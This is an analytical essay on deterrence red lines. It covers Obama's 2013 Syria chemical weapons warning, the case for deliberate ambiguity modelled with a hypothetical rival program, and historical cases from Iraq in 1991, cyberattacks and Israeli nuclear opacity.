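Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck rebel-held suburbs in Ghouta, on two sides of Damascus. Human Rights Watch (2013) examined witness accounts and rocket remains and found strong evidence that government forces had fired the rockets. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) reached the same conclusion with high confidence, citing an intercepted conversation in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons. United Nations inspectors, who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier attacks, confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Assad denied responsibility, and Russia blamed the rebels.

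The American government estimated that the Ghouta attack killed 1,429 people, including at least 426 children, and called the figure preliminary. Human Rights Watch reported hundreds of deaths, and British intelligence reported at least 350. French analysts counted 281 bodies in videos but thought the true total might approach 1,500. The White House did not publish its method, so outsiders could not reconcile the numbers. But even the lowest count exceeded the American estimate of deaths from all the earlier attacks combined, and Obama never suggested that Ghouta was too small to cross his line.

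### From air strikes to an agreement

Obama prepared to fire cruise missiles at Syrian military targets, with Britain and France taking part. On 29 August the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion supporting military action in principle, and Prime Minister David Cameron said he would respect the result. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval.

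Obama later explained the decision to the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, whose *The Obama Doctrine* (2016) lists among his reasons the British vote, the inspectors still on the ground and doubts about his legal authority. He also worried that missiles could not safely destroy the chemical weapons themselves, so Assad might survive the strike and boast of it. Obama said he was "very proud of this moment", although he had known that pausing would hurt him politically. By then he rejected the idea of bombing to protect American credibility. In a radio interview, Northern Public Radio's *The Obama Doctrine* (2016), Goldberg said Obama thought that proving you are willing to bomb someone is about the worst reason to do it.

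France had been ready to strike and learned of the change at the last moment. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether Obama's policy was wise, but say its "bungled" execution needlessly harmed relations between Washington and Paris. The three allies had tried to coordinate their warnings to Assad, but their response to Ghouta was disorganised.

A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7, but the full Congress looked likely to refuse and never voted. Obama told Goldberg that he took Vladimir Putin aside at a summit in St Petersburg in early September and said a strike would be unnecessary if Putin made Assad get rid of the weapons. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to do it. Russia took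 up the idea the same day, and Syria soon accepted.

American and Russian negotiators agreed on a timetable on 14 September. On 27 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to eliminate its chemical weapons program by the middle of 2014. If Syria broke the terms, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, but doing so would take another vote, which Russia could veto. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, some months late, and crews destroyed them aboard an American ship and at plants abroad.

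### Chlorine, missiles and hidden bombs

Chlorine attacks began in April 2014, before the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons was complete. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine because it is an industrial chemical, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria had just joined, bans its use as a weapon. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, later blamed Assad's forces for several of the attacks. The United States condemned the attacks but did not respond with military strikes.

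Syrian forces returned to sarin in March 2017, and on 4 April an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than eighty people. President Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase used for the attack. He had enforced a line against sarin, but it was unclear whether it covered chlorine. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, described increasingly clear signs that Assad's forces were using chemical weapons again, with reports of chlorine in Eastern Ghouta. In February 2018 a commentary in the legal publication Justia Verdict (2018) noted that the American defense secretary, James Mattis, had acknowledged the repeated chlorine attacks but stressed that sarin concerned him more. In April a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed 43 people, and American, British and French missiles hit three chemical weapons sites.

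Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019. They attributed nearly all to the regime and found that about 90 percent came after Ghouta.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy any chemical weapons he had left. Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites in 2013, but the OPCW suspects there were about a hundred more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors visited some of these sites and found dozens of undeclared munitions. Syria's mission to the OPCW listed 54 bombs like those Assad's government had used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48 (2026). By September the authorities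 had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The inspectors also recovered thousands of pages of documents, which may eventually show how Assad's officers understood the American warnings.

### Why the warning did not deter Assad

Obama's warning did not prevent the attacks, though it may have delayed or limited them. The first reports of gas came about four months after he spoke, and the attacks stayed small until Ghouta. Because the warning did not specify a quantity, the Syrian army may have been using salami tactics, keeping each attack too small to provoke a response, or it may not yet have seen a need for anything larger.

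Bowen, Knopf and Moran (2020), in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, explain the outcome with three factors: the credibility of the threat, the target's motivations, and the assurance that the target will be left alone if it complies. They argue that governments usually rely on "resolve plus bombs", a show of toughness backed by air power, and that this was not enough to change Assad's calculations. Assad wanted above all to stay in power, and he feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike.

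Assad also had little assurance that the United States would leave him alone if he complied. In the same answer in which he drew the line, Obama said that Assad had lost legitimacy and needed to step down, so Assad could obey the warning about gas and still face American pressure to give up his office. He had further reason for doubt because Muammar Gaddafi had surrendered Libya's unconventional weapons programs, and NATO had later helped rebels overthrow him.

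The three scholars extended this argument in a book. Chris Quillen, who spent more than thirty years in American intelligence, reviews it with some scepticism in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen 2026). He thinks they sometimes infer from Assad's use of sarin that he felt threatened, which makes their explanation hard to test. He also asks why Assad used no gas in December 2024, when his rule was about to end. The scholars reply that his army was too weak and the collapse too fast. That is plausible, since Assad's forces barely fought with any weapon in those final days, but it means that his fear of losing power cannot by itself predict when he would use gas.

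The American assessment of Ghouta also suggests a less desperate motive for the earlier attacks. American analysts believed that the regime saw chemical weapons as one tool among many and had used them mainly to gain the upper hand or break a stalemate over particular pieces of ground. A commander with that aim has less at stake than a ruler fighting for survival, so the threat of a limited air strike might have outweighed the gain if Assad had believed that even a small attack would bring one. These attacks were probably the easiest to deter, but Obama's wording seemed to exempt them.

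Assad may not have personally decided on the Ghouta attack. American analysts described him as the ultimate decision maker for the chemical program and judged that regime officials had directed the attack. But in September 2013 the newspaper Bild am Sonntag, citing German intelligence, reported that Syrian commanders had spent months asking permission to launch chemical attacks and that the presidential palace had refused. If the report was right, the warning may have restrained Assad but not his officers.

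### How the threat of force helped to disarm Syria

The Syrian government ignored a deterrent threat but then yielded to a compellent one. Jeffrey Knopf, who works at Middlebury's institute in Monterey, called this "a nice little academic mystery" in an interview with Middlebury. Scholars expect compellence to be harder than deterrence because a leader who gives in to a compellent threat does so publicly.

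Differences between the two threats help explain why Assad defied the first and complied with the second. In August 2012 Obama did not specify how he would respond or how much chemical activity would trigger a response. In September 2013 Assad faced American warships in the Mediterranean and a demand that he give up an entire class of weapon on a timetable. He also had reason to think complying would help him survive. Quillen reports the authors' view that Russian diplomacy provided the only successful assurance that Assad could stay in power. The agreement added to that assurance, because foreign governments needed his cooperation for months to find and remove the chemicals.

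It is unclear how much the threat contributed. When Syria accepted the Russian proposal, Congress seemed likely to reject a strike, and Kerry had just said that any attack would be "unbelievably small". But Russia had little reason to press its ally to disarm unless it thought the United States might still strike. The threat was probably necessary, but it probably would not have worked without Russia.

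The agreement also removed far more than the planned strike could have. Missiles can wreck aircraft and headquarters, but hitting a store of nerve agent may spread it to people nearby. However, Bowen, Knopf and Moran call the result only a "partial success", and the discoveries of 2026 support them. Seventy-nine munitions matter even beside 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, because the attack on Khan Shaykhun used a single sarin bomb.

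### Credibility elsewhere

Supporters of a strike had argued that far more than Syria was at stake. A Carnegie Endowment commentary of September 2013 warned that Iran and North Korea were watching and that inaction would send "a terrible signal to all potential adversaries". When Russia seized Crimea about six months later, many critics blamed Obama's reversal. In *President Obama's Atlantic Interview* (2016), Hof, a former State Department adviser on Syria, criticised Obama for defending words without action and for dismissing the idea that he had emboldened Putin.

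Obama replied to Goldberg that Putin had invaded Georgia in 2008, while George W. Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were fighting in Iraq. The example shows that a reputation for using force does not reliably restrain Russia near its borders, though the Syrian reversal may still have influenced Putin. However, Russia had ample local reasons to act in Ukraine, including the fall of a friendly president in Kyiv and its naval base in Crimea, and the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine.

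Research on reputation gives each side some support. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied how governments judged their opponents' threats before the Second World War, during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. He found that leaders looked mainly at an opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word in the past. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his ultimatums over Berlin lapse, but Western officials did not take his later threats less seriously. On this view, Iran and North Korea would have learned little from Syria about how the United States would act where its interests were greater.

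Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They point out that historians of crises see only the disputes that happened, while a good reputation may matter mostly by discouraging challengers from starting one. They also argue that governments learn about a rival's interests partly from its past conduct. Their statistical tests across many countries found a close connection between a state's past conduct and later challenges to it, and the effect extended beyond the circumstances of the earlier dispute. Countries that back down may differ from others in ways the statistics don't capture, but the study is still a good reason to doubt that reputation never matters.

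Assad's conduct after Obama's reversal does not fit the claim that one unenforced line destroyed American credibility. If it had, Assad should have been the first to take advantage. He did turn to chlorine within months, but investigators have attributed no sarin attack to his forces between the 2013 agreement and March 2017, two months after Obama left office. Quillen's review attributes the return to sarin to Assad's belief that the danger of an American response had faded with the change of president. Assad also had much less sarin after 2013, so his restraint may have owed more to disarmament than to fear, though neither explanation supports the claim.

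The record does not show that a strike in 2013 would have deterred Assad from further chemical attacks. A decade after Ghouta, a writer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued that an attack might not have changed his calculations. The 2017 strike gives that argument some support, because Assad's forces used chlorine at Douma a year later. However, Trump's officials had left them unsure whether the red line covered chlorine. Chemical attacks later stopped, but by then Assad was winning the war.

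The damage among allies is easier to document. Lewis and Tertrais show it for France. Singh (2016) noted in *Red Line Revisited* that Philip Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, believed the United States should have struck. Allies who had prepared to act with Washington saw it change course directly, while adversaries had to guess what the episode meant for them.

### Declaring a line and declaring it loosely

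Only some of these failures came from declaring the line publicly. After Ghouta, Obama resented being in the commitment trap that any public line can create. His line also did nothing to limit the use of other weapons, and Assad's forces killed far more people with bullets and ordinary bombs than with gas.

Most of the other failures came from wording the line loosely. A threat against any confirmed use of a chemical weapon, including chlorine, would have removed the argument over how much use crossed the line and made the later chlorine attacks harder to treat as a lesser offence. It would still have left open how much proof was enough. The White House took from April to June 2013 to become confident about attacks that had already happened, and its hesitation gave Assad more evidence that small attacks were safe. A government can decide beforehand what evidence it will act on, and from which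 sources, even if it keeps that standard private.

The lack of a prepared response was even more serious. Obama had a year between his warning and Ghouta to agree with Britain and France on what they would do and find out whether their legislatures would support it. Instead, he found out in public, over about ten days. Congress might well have refused him in 2012 too, but then he would have learned before making the threat that he could not count on carrying it out, and could have chosen a smaller response or said nothing.

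A better-worded red line would not have changed Assad's fear of the rebels or his belief that Washington wanted him gone. To give him a reason for restraint, Obama would have had to tell him that he would be safer without gas while publicly demanding that he leave office. The 2013 agreement resolved that contradiction in Assad's favour. He gave up most of his chemical weapons and ruled for another eleven years.

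## The argument for deliberate ambiguity

Once Obama had drawn a public line in Syria, he had to enforce it or openly abandon it. A government can avoid that choice by leaving its rivals to guess what it would do. In the 1990s American officials refused to say whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, a policy they called "calculated ambiguity". William Cohen, then secretary of defense, said in 1998 that the policy helped American security by keeping potential attackers unsure of the response (quoted in Sagan 2000, *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*).

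Supporters of ambiguity expect a rival that doesn't know where the line is to keep well away from it. They also expect ambiguity to leave the threatening government free to choose its response, and to keep it from implying that it will accept anything just short of a stated limit. How realistic these expectations are depends heavily on which part of the red line the government leaves unclear.

### How far a rival would go

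An invented example shows when uncertainty about what would trigger an attack should make a rival more cautious. The rival chooses how far to take its program, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reaching level x is worth x to the rival, so without a threat it would go to 100. If the threatening state attacks, the rival loses K.

Suppose the state declares a line at 60 and will certainly attack if the rival passes it. The rival can stop at 60 and gain 60. If it passes the line, it will be attacked however far it goes, so its best choice is to go to 100 and end up with 100 − K. It therefore stops at 60 if K is more than 40.

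Now suppose the state says nothing, and the rival thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The rival is safe below 40 and certain to be attacked above 80. In between, the chance of an attack at level x is (x − 40)/40, which is one in four at 50 and one in two at 60. Each further step adds 1 to the rival's gain and K/40 to its expected loss, so if K is more than 40, no step into the uncertain range is worth taking by itself. But the rival can also go straight through the range to 100 and accept the attack. Stopping at 40 is better than that only if K is more than 60.

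| Loss from an attack (K) | Line declared at 60 | Line thought to be anywhere from 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rival goes to 100 | Rival goes to 100 |
| 50 | Rival stops at 60 | Rival goes to 100 |
| 70 | Rival stops at 60 | Rival stops at 40 |

An ambiguous line restrains the rival more than a declared one if the loss K is 70, but not at all if K is 50. The hidden line needs a heavier threat because a rival who stops at 40 gives up 60, while one who stops at 60 gives up only 40. If the rival could narrow the range to 50 to 70, it would stop at 50 as long as K exceeded 50. In this example, the threatened punishment must rise by one point for each point earlier that the rival stops.

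A state may not carry out its threat. If p is the chance that it does, the expected loss is pK, which replaces K throughout. With a loss of 70, a rival that thinks the state 90 percent likely to act expects to lose 63, and a hidden line works. At 80 percent the expected loss is 56, and only a declared line works. Below about 57 percent, neither does. A state whose will is in doubt therefore has the most to lose by hiding its line. Sagan gives the general rule that deterrence requires the loss from punishment, multiplied by its probability, to exceed the gain, and not uncertainty, as people often say.

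A declared line can produce the same caution as a hidden one if the rival has poor control over where it ends up. Suppose the line is publicly set at 60, but the rival's actual level may miss its aim by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely. If it aims at 50, it crosses the line only when it overshoots by more than 10, which happens a quarter of the time. If it aims at 60, it crosses half the time. The probability of crossing is again (x − 40)/40, as with the hidden line, except that x is now the level the rival aims for. As long as the errors average out, the rival behaves as it did before, including giving up on restraint when K is 50. People running a program that often surprises them may therefore be cautious even when the threat is clear.

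The example assumes that the rival cares only about average outcomes, chooses once and cannot test the line first. It also assumes that each step is worth as much as the last. If later steps were worth less, the rival might stop partway through the uncertain range and accept a modest risk.

For sabotage, the most doubtful assumption is that the rival keeps its gain after an attack. If a successful attack instead destroys the whole gain but does the rival no other harm, a declared line holds when the chance of a successful attack is above 40 percent, and a hidden line holds when it is above about 57 percent. Ambiguity still brings more caution when the threat is strong and fails sooner when it is weak.

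### Leaving something to chance

The classic argument that an uncertain threat can deter appears in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling begins by warning against vague threats. A state that says it *may* attack admits that it can still choose whether to do so. If attacking would also harm the state itself, its rival will guess that it won't attack, and the state will confirm that guess if it then does nothing.

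Schelling makes an exception for threats that the threatener doesn't fully control. He imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Nobody would believe that the driver would crash on purpose, but the speeding car may crash by accident until the hitchhiker gives way. Schelling argues that a Soviet move against the West similarly raised the risk that a false alarm, a panic or a misreading would start a war that neither side had chosen. That risk could deter Moscow even if it was sure that Washington would never decide to start a nuclear war.

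Such a threat combines a small p with an enormous K. In the example above, a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 50. The threat also does less harm to the state that makes it if deterrence fails. A state that has threatened certain war must then fight or lose face, whereas one that has created a 5 percent risk of war will probably avoid it.

However, Schelling's uncertainty is about whether disaster will follow, and a government cannot create it by keeping quiet about its limits. He says that an announcement cannot create it either, and that the government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control. A rival also learns very little about the risk of an accident by probing. Schelling remarks that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe. By contrast, each unanswered step reveals more about a hidden line,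 because a rival who reaches 50 unharmed learns that the line is probably not between 40 and 50.

A threat that leaves something to chance may also be carried out when the rival has done nothing wrong. Schelling notes that a watchdog that bites trespassers may bite passers-by too. If q is the chance of an attack when the rival stops, the force of the threat is only (p − q)K. A vague trigger can raise the rival's estimate of q, because a rival that does not know the limit cannot be sure that any given level of restraint will keep it safe.

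### Vague laws

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity by pointing out that the law constantly relies on undefined words such as "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour. They add that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is unusually fragile. Economists who have studied vague laws only partly support this argument.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, model someone who must decide how carefully to behave before knowing where a court will set the standard. In one example, a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields can run fewer trains or spend more on devices that catch the sparks. Uncertainty gives the railway a reason to take less care, because it might get away with carelessness, but also a reason to take more care than the law would have required, because each extra precaution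 improves its chances in court.

Which pull is stronger depends largely on the penalty for a slight violation. If a railway that barely fails the standard must pay for all the damage, it may well take more care than the standard requires. If it must pay only for the extra damage its violation caused, it pays almost nothing for a slight violation, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. Either result can occur even when judges are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. People who dislike risk lean further towards excessive care.

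A graduated response, with mild measures for a small violation and severe ones for a large one, is safer than an all-or-nothing threat. But it resembles the lenient damage rule in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), and if the red line is hidden, it gives a rival little reason to stay well short of the line. Hendrycks and Khoja want both an escalation ladder and room for ambiguity, and these may partly undermine each other.

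Courts also have advantages that governments lack. A judge loses nothing by imposing a fine, whereas a state that attacks a rival may suffer retaliation. Courts publish their decisions, so a vague standard becomes clearer with each case. Some legal scholars doubt that vagueness helps even in court. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article in a Yale law journal, offers a different model in which less uncertainty generally increases compliance.

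### Games with a hidden threshold

Experiments on climate change have tested what people do when they know a threshold exists but not where it is. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at a euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to every member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

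Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the required number after everyone had paid. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but did not have to keep their pledges.

The theory predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips. One of the last expensive chips costs a student 95 cents after her own 5-cent return. If the range is 145 to 155, buying the chip lowers her chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 140 to 160, it lowers the chance by only five points, which is worth 75 cents, so she should keep her money.

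| Chips needed | Groups, out of ten, that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The students behaved much as the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 games, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range doubled to 140 to 160, every group lost. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but not when they were unsure where the threshold lay. If governments behave similarly, a state can more safely be vague about its response than about its trigger.

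There are several reasons to doubt that condition. Much of the collapse came from the temptation to let other people pay, whereas a government deciding about its own program does not share the burden of restraint with nine others. The students had to reach a threshold, while a rival state has to stay below one, and a red line, unlike a threshold in nature, is set by a government that can bluff and bargain. The students also knew the exact odds, which governments never do. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, when experiments hide the odds as well, some groups do worse than they would with known odds and others do about the same.

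Still, people in the games move abruptly from caution to giving up as a threshold becomes less certain, as the rival does in the example when K is 50. Uncertainty also doesn't reliably make people assume the worst. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. A government that badly wants to continue with a program may be just as optimistic about a rival's hidden line.

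An unstated line can still have some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold.

### Conduct just short of the limit

A declared line at 60 encourages the rival to go right up to 60. If the state does not mind that, it gains nothing by making the rival stop at 40, and if it does mind, it could declare a line at 40. In the example, the rival would respect that line under the same condition as the hidden line, a loss of more than 60, because in both cases it compares 40 with 100 − K.

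So why hide the line at all? The likely reason is that the state wants a rival to stop at 40 but would not go to war over 41. If it declared a line at 40, it would have to attack over a small violation or lose credibility. With a hidden line, it can hope for the same restraint and reserve its attack for something worse. That is a real advantage, and I think it is the best reason for ambiguity about a trigger. ​

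But this advantage relies on the rival not finding out. If it drifts past 40, perhaps unintentionally, nothing happens, and it revises its guess upwards. Salami tactics work as well on a hidden line as on a public one, and with a hidden line the threatener cannot accuse the rival of breaking a known rule.

### The warning to Iraq in 1991

Shortly before the Gulf War, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, American officials tested whether ambiguity would preserve their flexibility. In a letter to Saddam Hussein, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President George H. W. Bush warned against the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and terrorism against the coalition. He was fairly clear about what would trigger a response but did not specify what it would be, writing that Americans would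 demand the strongest possible response and that Iraq would "pay a terrible price".

Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, met Secretary of State James Baker in Geneva on 9 January and refused to carry the letter, as Bush reported in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991). But Baker had warned Aziz in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the coalition would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that such an attack could also bring nuclear retaliation.

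According to the memoirs that Sagan quotes, Bush and his advisers had already met at Camp David in December and ruled out using nuclear weapons, even in reply to a chemical or biological attack, and they saw no reason to tell Iraq.

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war, and the former head of its military intelligence later said that Saddam had been certain of nuclear retaliation. Sagan is sceptical, because Saddam's government had reasons to make this claim. It could win sympathy abroad as the victim of nuclear threats, and at home it could say it had saved the Iraqi people from annihilation instead of admitting that its leaders feared for themselves. Iraq also set fire to Kuwait's oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, although Bush's letter had warned against these too. The letter's vague threat therefore cannot explain why Saddam held back only from using chemical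 and biological weapons. Baker's plain threat to remove him applied specifically to those weapons, so it fits his behaviour better, though this does not prove that it deterred him.

The episode does show that ambiguity can leave a leader free to choose how to respond. Bush had warned of the strongest possible response to the burning of oil wells, and he ended the war with Saddam still in power. He faced no accusation of a broken promise comparable to the one Obama later faced over Syria. But his officials' memoirs later revealed that the nuclear hint had been a bluff. Sagan expected this to push later presidents towards more explicit threats, because adversaries would now discount vague ones.

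### Whether vague words bind a leader

Sagan doubts that ambiguity reliably keeps a president out of the commitment trap. He lists five things that affect a threat's credibility: the interests at stake, the likely cost of the rival's retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to that reputation if the leader fails to act. A rival can judge most of these in advance, whatever the leader says, so a new threat should change only the last.

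On this reasoning, the more a vague threat adds to deterrence, the more it limits the leader's freedom. He can escape this trade-off only if the rival overestimates his commitment, as Bush apparently hoped Saddam would.

President Kennedy's warnings about Cuba did not specify a response, but they still limited his choices. In September 1962 he said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States "would act" if Cuba became able to attack it. When American aircraft found the missiles in October, he remarked, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He told his advisers that doing nothing was no longer possible after what he had said.

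Sagan treats the Cuban missile crisis as the strongest example of the trap, but it also shows what ambiguity can achieve. Kennedy had made it fairly clear what would trigger a response, so he had lost much of his freedom to do nothing and felt bound to act. But he had not promised an air strike, so he could choose a naval blockade that gave Moscow time to withdraw.

Staying vague also takes discipline that large governments often lack. In 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf hinted publicly at harsher rules of war, and Vice President Dan Quayle said he couldn't imagine Bush using nuclear weapons before adding that no option was ruled out. In 1996 a Pentagon official named the nuclear bomb he would use against a suspected Libyan chemical weapons plant. The outcry was so great that the Pentagon denied considering a nuclear attack on the plant, which destroyed the ambiguity by reassuring Libya. Two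 years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Foreign governments could not be sure whether such statements were slips or changes of policy.

An unclear threat can also make a rival more dangerous. A government that cannot tell whether the other side means to retaliate or to strike first may authorize its officers to launch weapons without further orders if an attack kills its leaders. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam gave officers this authority over chemical and biological weapons in 1991, to be used if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter on the crisis, finds that Iraqi leaders also prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one. Such preparations are cautious, but they reduce the rival's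 expected loss without making it stop any sooner.

### The missing cyberattack

The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a military or even nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this ambiguity as a success. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation. No rival seems eager to find out where the line is, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

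Years without an attack are good evidence of deterrence only if an attack was likely without the threat. Suppose that, with no threat at all, the chance of a catastrophic attack on the grid were 2 percent a year. Ten quiet years would then happen about 82 percent of the time, so they would be almost no evidence of deterrence. If the chance were 30 percent a year, ten quiet years would happen by luck less than 3 percent of the time, and deterrence would be a much better explanation. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, though blacking out a large country is difficult and a rival has little to gain from it in peacetime.

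The comparison with Ukraine offers a little evidence of deterrence. Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 and attacked the grid again a year later, so at least one American rival had relevant skills and was willing to use them. Russia may have spared the United States because it feared retaliation, but it was already fighting in Ukraine and had no similar reason to cut power in the United States.

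Other rivals may be waiting for a better occasion. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies and appeared to be preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. If that is right, the threat of retaliation has not stopped China from preparing such attacks, though it may be one reason China has not carried them out.

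Even proof that rivals feared retaliation would not show that ambiguity caused the fear, because they might have feared a declared line just as much. A national blackout is so extreme that a rival can expect a severe response without being told where the threshold is. Smaller attacks are harder to deter this way. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast after a ransomware attack that American officials blamed on criminals in Russia. The following month, President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of sixteen kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits.

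## Israel: an unstated arsenal and a stated limit for Iran

Since the 1960s Israel's governments have refused to confirm or deny that they have nuclear weapons, a policy that historians call nuclear opacity. This policy conceals Israel's own capability. In 2012, by contrast, Netanyahu drew a red line on a picture of a bomb to show publicly what point in Iran's nuclear program would trigger a response.

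### What it means to "introduce" a weapon

Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East goes back at least to 1963, when Shimon Peres, then a senior defence official, told President Kennedy something close to it. The historians Avner Cohen and William Burr report in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) that Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, though most listeners would take the promise to mean that it had no nuclear weapons.

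In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an American defence official, pressed Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, on what "introduce" meant in Israel's promise. Warnke thought that having a weapon was enough to count as introducing it. Rabin maintained that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. Rabin's definition allowed Israel to build any number of bombs without breaking its promise.

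President Nixon's administration took up the dispute in 1969. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, wanted to restrain the Israeli program. His deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The obvious way to apply pressure was to withhold a delivery of Phantom fighter jets, but Nixon declined to do so. In July, Packard and a State Department colleague asked Rabin what non-introduction meant, whether Israel would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and what it planned to do with its missiles, but he gave no answers.

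On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. No written record of the conversation is available, and when officials later asked for one, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote "have never seen" on the request. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised "no test, no declaration, no visibility", after which the White House stopped pressing. In October Rabin replied that Israel would not become a nuclear power, and in February 1970 he told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit that June.

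In effect, the United States had set a limit for another country's weapons program and then moved it from possessing a bomb to revealing one. According to The Washington Times (2009), Kissinger told Nixon in a July 1969 memorandum that he expected Israel to have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads. Stopping this would have required a showdown, and Kissinger suggested that Washington might settle for keeping Israel's possession from becoming an established international fact. The new limit was also easier to check, because other countries can usually detect a nuclear test and would almost certainly notice a declaration. Inspecting for possession was more difficult, and the American team that visited Dimona in 1969 found the visit too restricted for a full examination.

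Israel has apparently kept to this limit, though some scientists suspect that a flash an American satellite recorded far south of Africa in 1979 came from an Israeli nuclear test. The United States has helped by staying quiet. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced.

### An unacknowledged weapon and an unstated trigger

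A state can acknowledge its nuclear weapons without saying when it would use them, as the United States did in its dealings with Iraq in 1991. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it cannot publicly explain when it would use them.

Israeli leaders may still have precise limits in mind. In *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), Cohen reports that by the mid-1960s officials had identified four situations that might justify using nuclear weapons: an Arab army breaking through into populated areas, the destruction of the Israeli air force, massive air attacks or chemical or biological attacks on Israeli cities, and a nuclear attack. Such triggers are specific, though secret, and a rival could guess most of them because each would threaten the country's survival.

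Several governments have attacked Israel even though they probably believed it had nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria did so in 1973, and Iraq fired about forty conventionally armed missiles at it in 1991. Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. None of these attackers used chemical weapons against Israel or came close to overrunning it. Fear of nuclear retaliation may have limited the attacks, but Egypt and Syria mainly wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967 and lacked the strength to do much more.

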